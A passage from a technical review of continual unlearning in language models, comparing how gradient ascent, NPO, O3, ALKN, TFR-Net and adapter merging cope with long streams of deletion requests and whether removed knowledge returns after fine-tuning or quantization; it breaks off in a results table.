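All of these methods need only the probability a model gives to a text and the gradient of that probability. So the same program can remove forum posts, news articles or computer code from any language model whose weights the owner can train. It needs no extra component to recognise deleted topics and no knowledge of where the model stores them. Changing the objective means changing a line or two of code. FIT, by Xu and colleagues, takes advantage of this by treating six such methods as interchangeable.

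Each use of these methods still requires someone to assemble a suitable retain set and choose λ, β and the learning rate. NPO and the KL term also need a second model for comparison. Some parts can't be combined. Lee and colleagues could not add their retain terms to task vectors, because that method deliberately overfits a copy of the model to the forget set.

### How small losses add up

Wuerkaixi and colleagues call the build-up of small losses over a stream accumulative decline. A loss of one per cent per request, which would leave about 55 per cent of utility after 60 requests, leaves far less after 300:

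0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about five per cent. To keep 95 per cent after 300 requests, the forum could afford to lose only about 0.017 per cent each time. On a test with 10,000 questions, that is fewer than two answers, far too few for an ordinary single-shot experiment to detect.

This calculation assumes that every request does the same relative damage, but the direction of the updates also matters. If 300 updates of equal size point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the weights end up about 17 times as far from the start as after one update (the square root of 300). If all 300 point the same way, the distance is 300 times as large. Requests to a cooking forum have a lot in common, so the distance would probably be between these two values.

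In 2024, MUSE included an early test of repeated unlearning, in which a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights had to unlearn four sets of news text in sequence. The test used gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without retain terms. MUSE reports that utility tended to fall considerably as the number of requests grew. Each request also added to the total amount of text removed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. In a companion test that removed each set in a single run, utility also fell as the sets got larger.

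The methods also greatly reduced utility after a single request. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO left none. NPO with a KL term, the best of the protected versions, lowered it from 55.2 to 45.4, a relative loss of 18 per cent. Four successive losses of 18 per cent would leave less than half of the original score.

Lee, Rim and colleagues ran a longer sequence on OPT-2.7B, with ten batches of 32 passages each. Under plain gradient ascent, classification accuracy fell by more than 18 points. The score on four dialogue tests, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference reply, fell from 13.7 to 0.47. Both scores reached their lowest point after two batches. In a separate single-batch test, the dialogue score fell to 1.2. Most of the damage therefore came at the start, and later batches could do little more.

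Their version with matched predictions is a better example of a method that works once and then fails. Unlearning one batch lowered classification accuracy by 1.6 points and the dialogue score by 0.4 points. After ten batches, the drops were 9.6 and 7.1 points. The drop in classification accuracy grew more slowly than the number of batches, but the drop in the dialogue score grew about 18-fold. The single-batch result would have given a developer little reason to expect the model to lose half of its dialogue score.

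The decline is sometimes sudden. When Dou and colleagues removed ten books in turn from Llama-3.1-8B and six from Mistral-7B, general abilities dropped sharply at particular steps under gradient ascent, gradient ascent plus ordinary retain training, and task vectors. One likely reason is that a long answer depends on many tokens in a row, so a small further loss in accuracy per token can look like a collapse in the finished answers. A model that picks an acceptable token 99 per cent of the time produces 100 tokens without an error in about 37 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent, it does so in fewer than one attempt in 100.

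### Why later requests do more damage

Later requests can also do more harm than earlier ones of the same size. Deleting some material often weakens the model's knowledge of similar material that nobody has yet asked to remove. When a request for that material arrives, the model has already partly forgotten it, so the usual amount of unlearning is too much. Wuerkaixi and colleagues call this cascading degradation.

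The overshoot can be large. Let p be the probability of the correct answer to a question with two possible answers. Gradient ascent lowers the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), at a rate proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the retain model would give it 0.3. The forum works out how many steps take p from 0.9 to 0.3 and uses that number for every request. If earlier deletions have already lowered p for another member's answer to 0.5, the same number of steps lowers it to about 0.00002.

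The overshoot is so large because most of the steps in the first case are spent moving p away from 0.9, where the update is weak. The half-forgotten answer starts outside that region, so the update is at full strength from the first step.

Task vectors also overshoot, but for a different reason. The fine-tuned copy first has to relearn whatever the model has lost. The less the model retains, the larger the gradients during relearning and the longer the resulting task vector. Subtracting a longer vector changes the model's weights more, even though there was less to remove.

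Wuerkaixi and colleagues looked for this effect on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, by removing five groups of authors in sequence using NPO with ordinary retain training. The probability that the model gave to each later group's answers had already fallen substantially before that group was removed. They then removed each group separately, starting from the original model every time, and adjusted the learning rates so that forgetting was about equal in both procedures. Utility fell more in the sequence than in the separate runs, and the gap widened with each successive group.

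This comparison shows that the requests affect one another, since otherwise the losses in the sequence would match those in the separate runs. It doesn't prove that overshooting is the whole cause, because three deletions may also leave a model more easily damaged by any further update.

A further experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between removing news articles and removing Harry Potter books, so that consecutive requests had little in common. Removing a book after a set of news articles reduced utility less than removing one book after another. The single-shot methods got much worse again when the requests returned to news. General fragility would not explain why the loss depends on what the model had already unlearned, although news articles and novels also differ in other ways.

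The table shows the main TOFU results for Phi-1.5, a small open model, with four authors removed per task. The forget score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones about the authors just removed. It started above 0.96, and a score of about 0.35 counts as enough forgetting. Utility started at 0.52. DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the original answers.

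| Method | Forget score, task 1 | Forget score, task 5 | Utility after task 1 | Utility after task 3 | Utility after task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA+GD | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| GA+KL | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| NPO+GD | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| NPO+KL | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DPO+GD | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
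| Task vectors | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

On the first task, NPO+GD reached roughly the right level of forgetting and kept 92 per cent of the model's utility. After five tasks utility was 0.18, whereas it would have been about 0.35 if each later task had removed the same proportion as the first. The five tasks removed 8, 7, 15, 19 and 40 per cent of the remaining utility in turn, so the fifth loss was proportionally about five times the first.

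Plain NPO has the highest final utility in the table, mainly because it forgot so little; its forget score was still 0.84 after the first task. GA+GD went from forgetting too little to forgetting far too much, with a score of 0.57 on the first task and 0.10 on the fifth. One would expect this from a fixed procedure applied to material the model had increasingly lost.

The figures in one way understate how badly single-shot methods would do on a real stream of requests. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that most of these methods overshot by the second or third task at a constant learning rate, so they halved the rate after every task. By the fifth task it was a sixteenth of its original value, and NPO+GD still had its worst loss there. A forum could not keep halving the rate for long, because by the twentieth request it would be about 500,000 times smaller than at the start and the model would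 hardly forget anything.

The figures may also exaggerate the speed of the decline. The utility score is a harmonic mean of several measures, and one bad result lowers a harmonic mean even more than a geometric mean. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.8 and 0.1 is 0.18. So a fall from 0.52 to 0.18 doesn't mean the model lost two thirds of everything it could do.

The Harry Potter results are clearer. Despite its brake, NPO scored exactly zero on both utility tests, with either retain term, after removing three books in sequence from a Llama 2 model. One of the tests covered general text unrelated to Harry Potter. Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training did slightly better, scoring 0.12 and 0.20, against 0.69 and 0.76 for the original model.

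### What the toy proposition proves

Wuerkaixi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They take two datasets of n examples each, with the examples in matched pairs. The two members of a pair have the same label and resemble each other more than they resemble anything outside the pair. A logistic regression model unlearns the first dataset by gradient ascent and then the second, for T steps. The comparison is a model that unlearns only the second. They prove that

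change on the second dataset, after the first > change on the second dataset alone + T·C·√n,

where C is a positive constant that depends on the data. (Their statement of the result lists the datasets in the opposite order, but the proof follows this one.) A corollary extends it to longer sequences in which at least one earlier dataset resembles the current one.

The inequality measures how far the model's parameters move, weighted by the data, which equals the total change in the model's scores on the examples it is unlearning. Under the proposition, a related earlier deletion therefore makes the model overshoot on the next target. The inequality does not directly measure the effect on utility, which depends on all the other data.

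Other assumptions limit how far the proof applies to language models. In logistic regression, the inputs stay the same while the weights change, but updating one layer of a language model changes the inputs to every layer above it. The proof also requires examples within a dataset to have very little in common, whereas any two English sentences share a good deal. Finally, it covers only plain gradient ascent for a fixed number of steps. If training instead stopped once the model had forgotten enough, the second deletion would finish sooner.

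One part of the result does carry over, because the proof relies on the factor 1 − p, which also appears when a language model turns scores into probabilities in its final step. Language models therefore share the mechanism that the proposition identifies, but only experiments such as the one on TOFU can show how much of the damage it causes. The proposition also suggests that a remedy would need to adjust the amount of unlearning to what the model still retains, which is the aim of ALKN.

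### Shared words and interference

Cascading degradation affects texts that somebody will later ask to remove, but similar requests can also damage language that nobody wants to remove. Hundreds of departing members will have written "preheat the oven" or "season to taste", and each deletion makes the model less likely to produce those phrases as well as the personal details around them. The shared phrases are suppressed again with every deletion, whereas the personal details are suppressed only once because they differ from member to member.

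Suppose that each request lowers the probability of "preheat" at the start of a recipe by five per cent of its current value. After 60 requests, the probability is less than a twentieth of its original value. After 300, it is about one five-millionth of that value, and the model can no longer write an ordinary recipe. Correct unlearning would instead let the probability settle at the level that the remaining members' posts support.

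Xu and colleagues regard the repeated removal of similar content as one of three main causes of collapse, along with unstable updates and excessive parameter drift. They argue that texts with similar meanings produce nearly the same gradient, so n such texts push the weights about n times as far in one direction. They also plot how the probability of shared tokens would fall towards zero, but the curve is estimated from this argument, not measured. The estimate assumes that the gradients are almost perfectly aligned, but their own example, "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", shows that similar sentences can differ in the word that matters.

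A retain term should offset part of this damage, since common words also appear in retained texts and ordinary training on those texts makes the words more likely again. In a stream of deletions, though, the first year's retain set includes posts by people who will leave in the third. If the forum uses ordinary retain training, every deletion before they leave trains the model on their posts again, and may strengthen its memory of text it will later have to forget.

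Later updates can also interfere with earlier deletions. Dou and colleagues retested the books they had already removed and found that some of the knowledge returned at later steps with every unlearning method they tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, some methods left the model better at continuing books outside the forget set than it had been before any unlearning. They suggest that the updates redistribute knowledge within the network, but they leave the cause open. If the forum found that an old deletion had failed, repeating it would require another update, which would carry the same risks.

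## What do methods designed for request streams do differently?

Repeated single-shot unlearning fails largely because every update changes the same weights and builds on the previous result. Methods designed for streams try to keep the updates for different requests separate. O3 leaves the original weights unchanged and puts all its changes into an adapter, whose influence it adjusts for each question. ALKN still edits the model, but it varies the strength of each update and spreads successive requests over different weights. Newer methods scale down selected parts of the network, or train a separate adapter for each request and merge the adapters.

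### O3: one adapter for all requests

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, introduced O3 and tested it on Llama 2 with seven billion weights. It needs no retain set. In an ordinary layer, the model multiplies an input h by a matrix of weights W. O3 freezes W and adds a second, much smaller calculation:

output = Wh + w(x) · ABh.

A has eight columns and B has eight rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together contain about 65,000. The number w(x) depends on the user's text x and sets how strongly the adapter acts.

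When a member leaves, the forum trains A and B on her data, with a refusal such as "I don't know" as the target answer. For multiple-choice questions, the target is a randomly chosen option. This is ordinary training towards a fixed target, so the loss has a lower bound, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

All requests share one adapter, so training it for a second member could undo what it learned for the first. To limit this, O3 adds a penalty from the second request onwards:

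L = L_refusal + λ · ‖(Aₜ₋₁)ᵀAₜ‖², with λ = 0.1.

The columns of A are the directions in which the adapter can push a layer's output. The penalty is zero when every column of the new A is at right angles to every column of the previous one, so for each request it favours directions that the last request didn't use.

On CLINC150, a set of short user requests that the model sorts by purpose, accuracy on the retained categories after three deletions was 21.8 per cent without the penalty and 97.0 per cent with it. Doubling λ to 0.2 weakened the forgetting, raising accuracy on the deleted categories from 35.0 to 51.2 per cent.

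Such a limit is to be expected, because the adapter has only eight columns. If the penalty ever reached zero, the new A would contain none of the previous request's directions, and this could undo the earlier deletion. The penalty also compares each request only with the one before, so a third request can reuse the directions of the first. Gao and colleagues appear to report forgetting only on the current request's data, which would not show whether the first deletion survived the third request.

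### How O3 sets the adapter's strength

A refusal adapter applied to every question would make the model refuse too often. O3 therefore trains a detector for each request to recognise inputs that resemble the forget set. The detector uses RoBERTa-large, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

O3 gives the detector its own small adapter and trains it on 80 per cent of the forget set. It hides 15 per cent of the tokens in each text, then trains the detector to represent the masked text much like the original and unlike the other texts.

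At each of its layers, the detector measures a new input's distance from the average forgotten text, adjusted for how widely the forgotten texts vary in each direction, and its similarity to the closest forgotten text. It combines the two into one score per layer. O3 fits a sphere around the forget set's scores and measures the new input's distance d from the sphere's surface.

The last step turns d into a weight. Let P(d) be the share of forgotten texts with a distance below d, according to a smooth curve fitted to them, and let d₀ be the midpoint of that curve. Then

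w = σ(10 · (1 − |P(d) − P(2d₀ − d)|)),

where σ is the function from SimNPO, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a typical forgotten text, d equals d₀, both values of P are 0.5, and w is almost exactly 1. For an unrelated text, one value of P approaches 1 and the other approaches 0. O3 calculates this weight for every past request and uses the largest.

The formula is odd because the quantity inside σ can't go below zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the adapter would act at half strength or more on every question, even unrelated ones. Either the program differs from the printed formula, or half strength does little harm. Some results favour the second explanation. When Gao and colleagues replaced the soft weight with an on-off switch, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of unrelated science questions, rose only from 80.9 to 83.0 per cent, while accuracy on the forgotten science questions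 rose from 9.3 to 38.0 per cent.

### What O3 achieved

On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, O3 handled three requests covering 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the authors. After the third, accuracy had fallen from 85.3 to 15.5 per cent on the forgotten data and from 85.8 to 84.9 per cent on the retained authors. On questions about real authors and world facts, the model lost 0.2 points.

A model ruined by gradient ascent scored 17.1 per cent on the same forgotten questions, so O3's 15.5 per cent is roughly the score of a model with no knowledge. A retain model, fine-tuned only on the retained data, might well score higher. Gao and colleagues compared O3 with such a model, using a statistic for which higher means more alike. O3 scored 0.93 after the first request and 0.87 after the third, when the best rival scored 0.77.

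In a longer test with five requests of two authors each, accuracy on forgotten data rose from 13.0 to 17.0 per cent, while accuracy on retained authors fell by half a point. With SOPO, the best competing method, which trains the whole model on refusals, accuracy rose from 24.4 to 54.2 per cent on forgotten data and fell by nine points on retained authors. The longest test had ten requests.

O3 did less well on CLINC150. In the main test, the model's accuracy on the deleted requests started near 100 per cent and was still 40.6 per cent after the third deletion. Its accuracy on the retained categories was 97.8 per cent.

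*Rotation Control Unlearning* (RCU, 2026) also works without a retain set and is designed to give successive requests separate directions. It treats each update as a rotation, with the angle controlling how much the model forgets, and uses a training penalty to push the rotation axes of different requests towards being perpendicular. Rotations in perpendicular planes don't interfere, so in the ideal case a later deletion would leave an earlier one untouched. As with O3, the penalty only encourages this separation, so some interference can remain.

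### The cost of a growing row of detectors

O3 trains 20 million weights, compared with 6,758 million for methods that update the whole model. Gao and colleagues also report that O3 adds only 5.6 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The model alone needs 13,215 million operations, the detector adds 709 million, and the adapter adds 40 million.

These figures match the compute needed to run one token through Llama 2 and through one copy of RoBERTa-large. But O3 runs every input through every past request's detector, and each detector has its own adapter, so the detectors can't share one pass. The next table shows how the compute would grow. Its last column assumes that each detector wrongly reacts to one unrelated question in 100, and that these errors are independent.

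| Requests so far | Extra computation per input token | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 54% | 10% |
| 60 | 322% | 45% |
| 300 | 1,611% | 95% |

By the nineteenth request, the detectors would use more computation per input token than the language model. The relative overhead is smaller when answers are long, because the detectors process only the question. With a 20-token question and a 180-token answer, the overhead after 60 requests is about 32 per cent. Running the detectors in parallel, as Gao and colleagues suggest, would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

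They also suggest replacing RoBERTa with the language model's own internal representations, which the model has to produce anyway. They estimate that this would cut the extra computation by 95 per cent. If one set of representations worked for every request, the extra computation would hardly grow with the number of requests, but this version has not been tested.

False alarms may be a harder problem than computation. O3 uses the largest weight, so a single mistaken detector can bring in the adapter at full strength. On ScienceQA, where each request removed a whole subject such as biology, the detectors separated forgotten from retained questions almost perfectly. On TOFU, where both kinds of question are about invented authors, they ranked a random forgotten question and a random retained one in the wrong order 2 to 8 per cent of the time. Members of a cooking forum write about the same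 dishes, so their posts would be more like the TOFU questions.

To compare new texts with forgotten ones, O3's detectors also need a stored numerical representation of every forgotten text. For each request, O3 also keeps a table for each layer of how the features vary together. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers with 1,024 features each, so at four bytes per number these tables alone take about 100 megabytes per request. The forum would be keeping a detailed profile of each member whose posts it erased, which would need a separate legal justification.

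### ALKN: adjusting each update to what remains

ALKN edits the weights directly, so the finished model runs exactly like the original and needs no detectors. Wuerkaixi and colleagues built it on task vectors, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight change, here multiplied by 0.8. ALKN's additions all concern the fine-tuning step and deal with both problems from the previous section, the overshoot on half-forgotten data and the steady build-up of damage.

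"Entropic soft labels" address the overshoot. Let π be the probability that the model gave to the correct token before the current request. ALKN multiplies that token's training loss by

ỹ = σ(10 · (π − 1)).

A token with π = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.27, about 40 times the 0.0067 that a token with π = 0.5 gets. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a token in proportion to 1 − π, so it pushes the π = 0.5 token five times as hard as the π = 0.9 token. With the soft labels, the π = 0.5 token gets only about an eighth of the push that the π = 0.9 token gets.

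This is the right correction if earlier deletions caused the low probability. But some private facts have a probability of 0.5 from the start, and ALKN would neglect those too.

The optimiser may also weaken the effect. Wuerkaixi and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the model has half-forgotten all of a member's posts to the same degree, the soft labels shrink every gradient by a similar factor, and Adam largely cancels the reduction. The labels should therefore work mainly by changing how much each token in a request contributes to the update relative to the others.

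The second addition limits which weights change. ALKN keeps a score m for every weight and updates only the weights with the highest scores. All weights are active at the start of a request, but only 30 per cent are still active at the end. At each training step, the rule for the scores is

m ← m + λ · G_u · G_r − μM.

G_u is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss on the forget set, G_r is the gradient of the loss on the retain set, and M is 1 for weights that earlier requests used and 0 for the rest. The middle term is supposed to favour weights that can change without harming retained knowledge. The last term steers each request towards unused weights.

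The sign of the middle term appears to be wrong. Fine-tuning moves a weight against G_u, so subtracting the task vector moves it in the direction of G_u. If G_r has the same sign as G_u, this raises the loss on the retain set, yet the printed rule gives those weights higher scores. The derivation in the paper's appendix drops a minus sign when substituting one equation into another. Restoring it would make the rule favour weights with opposite signs, as intended. The masks still helped in the experiments, perhaps because the program uses the correct sign, or perhaps because changing fewer weights helps in itself.

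Finally, ALKN uses a lower learning rate for weights that earlier requests have already used, to avoid unlearning the same features twice.

The last two additions soon stop distinguishing between weights as requests accumulate. If each request ends up with 30 per cent of the weights and never reuses any, three requests take up 90 per cent, and the fourth has to reuse some. Even if the weights were chosen at random, ten requests would cover about 97 per cent. Once M is 1 everywhere, the penalty lowers every score equally, so it no longer affects which weights are chosen, and every weight gets the same low learning rate. ALKN would then rely mainly on its soft labels and the middle term of the mask rule. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested it on at most seven requests, so their results provide little evidence about this later stage.

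### Did ALKN keep 95 per cent of the model's utility?

Wuerkaixi and colleagues state in their introduction that ALKN keeps more than 95 per cent of the model's utility after sufficient unlearning. Their main TOFU results, on the small model Phi-1.5, don't support this figure.

| After task | Forget score (target about 0.35) | Utility | Share of original utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.96 | 0.524 | 100% |
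| 1 | 0.370 | 0.513 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.485 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.463 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.458 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.331 | 0.453 | 87% |

Utility was below 95 per cent after the second task. The paper also reports a total loss of less than 0.06, but the table shows 0.07. The smaller figure matches the table only if counting starts after the first task.

On the harder Harry Potter test, the model kept 66 per cent of its score on related knowledge and 73 per cent on general text after requests to unlearn three books. This was still better than any rival method's result, but far below 95 per cent.

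Even so, ALKN is a clear improvement on the single-shot methods. Plain task vectors reached a similar forget score on TOFU but ended with a utility of 0.296. ALKN's fifth task removed only one per cent of the remaining utility, compared with 40 per cent for NPO with ordinary retain training. ALKN's utility losses shrank after the second task, although this may partly reflect a falling learning rate. Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the rate after each task for the other methods, but don't make clear whether they did the same for ALKN.

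Removing any one of the three additions lowered the final utility, to 0.335 without the soft labels, 0.389 without the masks and 0.377 without the lower learning rates. All three reduced versions also forgot more than the full method, so some of the lost utility may come from the extra forgetting. The version without masks was much closer than full ALKN to a retrained model in its predictions about the forgotten authors, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.011 on a measure where higher means closer.

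### TFR-Net: dimming parts of a frozen network

*Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced TFR-Net, which also freezes the weights but adds no adapter. It multiplies selected channels, the individual numbers that a layer passes on, by values between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves a channel unchanged and 0 turns it off.

For each request, TFR-Net estimates how much every channel matters to the forget set and to the retain set, and counts a channel as risky if it matters much more to the forget set. It keeps a running record of this risk and turns down channels that are repeatedly risky, while giving less weight to those whose risk fluctuates. It tracks risk across requests because the channels linked to the forgotten material changed considerably over 20 requests. Few of the channels that ranked highest at the first request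 still did so at the end, and others seemed to have taken over their function.

Turning down more channels with every request would gradually degrade the model. TFR-Net therefore turns some channels partly back on if they help with retained material and their risk is low now and was low in the past. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on retained material fell substantially in several tests without this step.

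A final check compares the loss on the retain set before and after the update. If it has risen by more than a set tolerance, TFR-Net cancels the update. This protects utility, but the departing member's data then remain in the model. A forum with a legal duty to delete them would need another method for such cases, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often TFR-Net cancelled an update. The check also doesn't prevent slow decline, because it compares the loss only with its value just before each update. With a tolerance of five per cent per request, the retain loss could grow by a factor of 2.7 over 20 requests.

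### Why O3 looks much weaker in TFR-Net's tests

Wu and colleagues ran 20 unlearning requests of eight examples each on LLaMA-7B, an older open model. The examples came from arithmetic problems, OpenBookQA or BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Their trade-off score is the harmonic mean of retained accuracy and 100 minus the accuracy on the forgotten examples. Averaged over the three datasets, TFR-Net scored 59.4, the next-best method 51.0 and O3 44.2.

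O3 did worse overall than TFR-Net because it forgot too little. Its retained accuracy was higher than TFR-Net's on arithmetic and BoolQ and about the same on OpenBookQA. But after 20 requests, the model still answered 60 per cent of the arithmetic problems it was supposed to forget, compared with none under TFR-Net.

One possible reason is the size of the requests. With eight examples, O3 would train a detector on six texts and calibrate it on the other two, whereas the requests in its own paper's TOFU tests had 40, 200 and 400 examples. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues also tried O3 with ten examples per request, and accuracy on the forgotten authors still fell to 23.7 per cent after three requests.

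The scoring method probably matters as well. For OpenBookQA and BoolQ, Wu and colleagues checked which possible answer the model rated most likely. Training a model to say "I don't know" makes a refusal more likely, but the model may still rate a correct "yes" above "no", and the test then counts the answer as remembered. On TOFU, Gao and colleagues scored the text the model wrote, so a refusal would count as forgetting. Wu and colleagues' version of O3 may also differ from the original. They describe its adapters but don't mention its detectors or report its settings.

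The two papers also test different kinds of forgetting. Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on the facts it would later have to forget. Wu and colleagues mention no such step for their three main datasets, so their model presumably solved the arithmetic problems through general skill. A retain model that had never seen those problems would solve most of them too. By that standard, a score of zero on the problems indicates excessive forgetting, yet it improves the trade-off score.

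Their TOFU results suggest that the rival methods also ran at very mild settings. Model utility was 0.3414 before unlearning, 0.3411 after O3 and 0.3415 after gradient ascent, which often wrecks models. O3 also hardly changed the privacy measures, and TFR-Net lowered the two privacy risks by only 5 and 3 per cent. These tests show that O3's results may not carry over to small, mixed requests. But the 15-point gap in the main comparison is poor evidence of how much better TFR-Net would be at deleting a member's posts.

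### Merging adapters that never met

The forum could also avoid the chain of updates. Wang and colleagues, working with models that handle images and text, start every request from the same original model. They train one adapter per request with gradient ascent and ordinary retain training, then merge all the adapters collected so far.

Simply adding the adapters already helps the model keep what it should retain. After 50 requests on ICU-Bench, the stream of invented medical reports and labour contracts, Qwen2-VL-7B with added adapters correctly answered 80.7 per cent of the image questions about retained people, compared with 47.8 per cent when the same training objective was applied in a chain. But it also forgot less, with 47.9 per cent accuracy on the forgotten people, compared with 15.2 per cent for the chain.

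The full method reduces conflicts between the adapters before adding them. It splits each adapter into component directions and keeps the six largest, which hold about 90 per cent of the adapter's total strength. It then scales down the few rows of numbers that would otherwise dominate the sum. Finally, it adjusts the directions so that different requests don't conflict, leaving directions that agree largely unchanged. In the 50-request test, this lowered accuracy on forgotten people to 31.4 per cent and raised accuracy on retained people to 85.4 per cent.

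Wang and colleagues fed the same 50 adapters to the program in their original order, in reverse and at random, and got identical scores each time. The order doesn't matter because each adapter starts from the same model and the merging step depends only on which adapters are in the collection. A member's deletion therefore doesn't depend on who left before her. The forum could also cancel a mistaken request by leaving out one adapter and merging the rest again.

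But an adapter trained independently can't take account of what the others have already removed. Each one may suppress a shared phrase such as "preheat the oven" as if it were still at full strength, and the merged model receives the combined effect. When Wang and colleagues left out one adapter at a time from a set of 20, the material it was supposed to remove often stayed partly forgotten because of the other 19. After they adjusted the directions, leaving out an adapter restored 12.6 points of accuracy on its material, up from 5.6, so the adapters interfered less but still overlapped.

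The opposite error is also possible. Retain training in an early adapter could strengthen the model's memory of people it must forget later. The adapters trained to forget those people won't correct for this, because they are trained from the original model.

The method still worked after 100 requests, the longest stream among these designs. Accuracy on forgotten people had fallen from 89.1 to 28.7 per cent, with no loss on general image questions. However, accuracy on retained people had also fallen, from 88.1 to 75.6 per cent. It was still 91.6 per cent after ten requests, so starting afresh each time slows the decline but does not stop it.

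### What does "efficient" mean for these methods?

Each of these methods saves something different and moves some of the cost elsewhere.

| Method | Retain data | What it keeps from past requests | Extra work when someone uses the model | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | No | A detector and features of the forgotten texts, for each request | All detectors read every input | 10 requests |
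| ALKN | Yes | One mark per weight | None | 7 requests |
| TFR-Net | Yes | A value and a short risk history per channel | Almost none | 20 requests |
| Adapter merging | Yes | One adapter per request | None | 100 requests |

The number of trainable weights, which Gao and colleagues emphasise, mainly affects memory. The usual optimiser keeps two running averages for each trained weight. At four bytes per number, these take about 54 gigabytes for all of Llama 2 and 0.16 gigabytes for O3's adapter. The saving in computation is much smaller, because each training step still runs the text through the whole model. O3 saves more computation by not using retain data, which halves the number of training examples.

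ALKN, by contrast, needs most of its extra memory during a request, when it stores a retain gradient and a mask score for every weight, along with the fine-tuned copy and the current model. For Llama 2, each of these lists takes roughly 13 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose storing the retain gradient as only −1, 0 or +1, which would shrink that list considerably. Between requests, ALKN needs only the marks that show which weights it has used, and their size stays the same however many members leave.

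Adapter merging stores a 92-megabyte adapter for each request, so 60 requests would need about 5.4 gigabytes, much less than one copy of the model. Merging 50 adapters took 98 seconds and merging 100 took 242 seconds, both without a graphics processor. Training each adapter takes most of the time, at about five minutes for each of three passes through the data. The forum would also have to keep the original model, with everybody's posts still in it, as the starting point for the next request.

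Which method needs less computation overall depends on how heavily people use the model. A forum that unlearns once a month runs 60 updates over five years, but it runs O3's detectors every time someone asks a question. For a busy service, a method with slow updates and no extra work per question could easily need less computation in total. O3 could be the better choice for a small forum that gets few questions and lacks the hardware to update a whole model.

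## Can removed knowledge be recovered, and what makes removal last?

Most tests of the stream methods end right after the last deletion, so they don't check whether later fine-tuning or quantization could bring the removed knowledge back.

### Suppressing an answer or removing what produces it

A model can stop giving an answer while still doing nearly all of the computation that produced it. Suppose a model is asked for a departed member's street, and it scores the correct street 2 points above the next-best word. An update that lowers the correct street's score by 3 points takes accuracy on that question from 100 per cent to zero. If the update acts close to the model's output, the earlier layers still compute everything they did before, and another small update can restore the answer.

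In their survey, Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression. They also distinguish robustness, meaning resistance to recovery attempts, from persistence, meaning that the removal survives later updates and ordinary use. A forum that keeps its model weights private mainly needs persistence, but a developer who publishes the weights needs both because anyone can then fine-tune them.

Researchers can tell suppression from removal by fine-tuning the unlearned model on part of the removed material and questioning it about the rest. If the model then gives answers that the fine-tuning didn't cover and that it couldn't have guessed, it must have kept them in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88 per cent after fine-tuning.

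### What fine-tuning and quantization bring back

By early 2025, other groups had found that the fine-tuning data doesn't have to come from the forget set. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a little training on unrelated text quickly restored removed knowledge. This requires being able to change the weights, as the forum and anyone who downloads a published model can.

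They also cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that quantization alone could restore such knowledge. This is possible because four-bit quantization, for example, rounds each weight to one of only 16 values. Suppose neighbouring values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moved every weight by 0.0003. Only about three weights in 100 would be close enough to a boundary to round to a different value, and the other 97 would round to the same value as they would have without unlearning.

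That danger applies to small updates. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent for 100 requests to Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, until its accuracy on the forget set was zero. Four-bit quantization left it at zero, and rewording the prompts or adding examples to them raised it to 0.03 per cent at most. Fine-tuning restored it to 78.2 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent before unlearning. But the unlearned model could no longer produce language at all, so it could hardly have revealed anything when quantized. A harder test would quantize a model that still worked after unlearning through small updates.

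### Four kinds of forgetting

These experiments are part of a larger study of which losses fine-tuning can reverse. Xu and colleagues compared six methods: gradient ascent alone and with either retain term, NPO alone and with the KL term, and random labels. They ran streams of 6 to 100 requests. The main tests removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, and other tests removed mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-7B. After each stream, they briefly fine-tuned the model on an amount of text matched to the amount removed.

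They call forgetting catastrophic if performance falls steeply on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible if relearning almost restores performance on the forget set. The table shows an example of each of the four possible outcomes on Yi-6B, which started with an accuracy of 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. This is presumably token accuracy, since the texts are not questions. RMU, one of four extra methods in the study, pushes the model's internal representation of forgotten texts towards a random target.

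| Outcome | Example | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | Forget / retain accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, reversible | Gradient ascent, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 / 6.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 |
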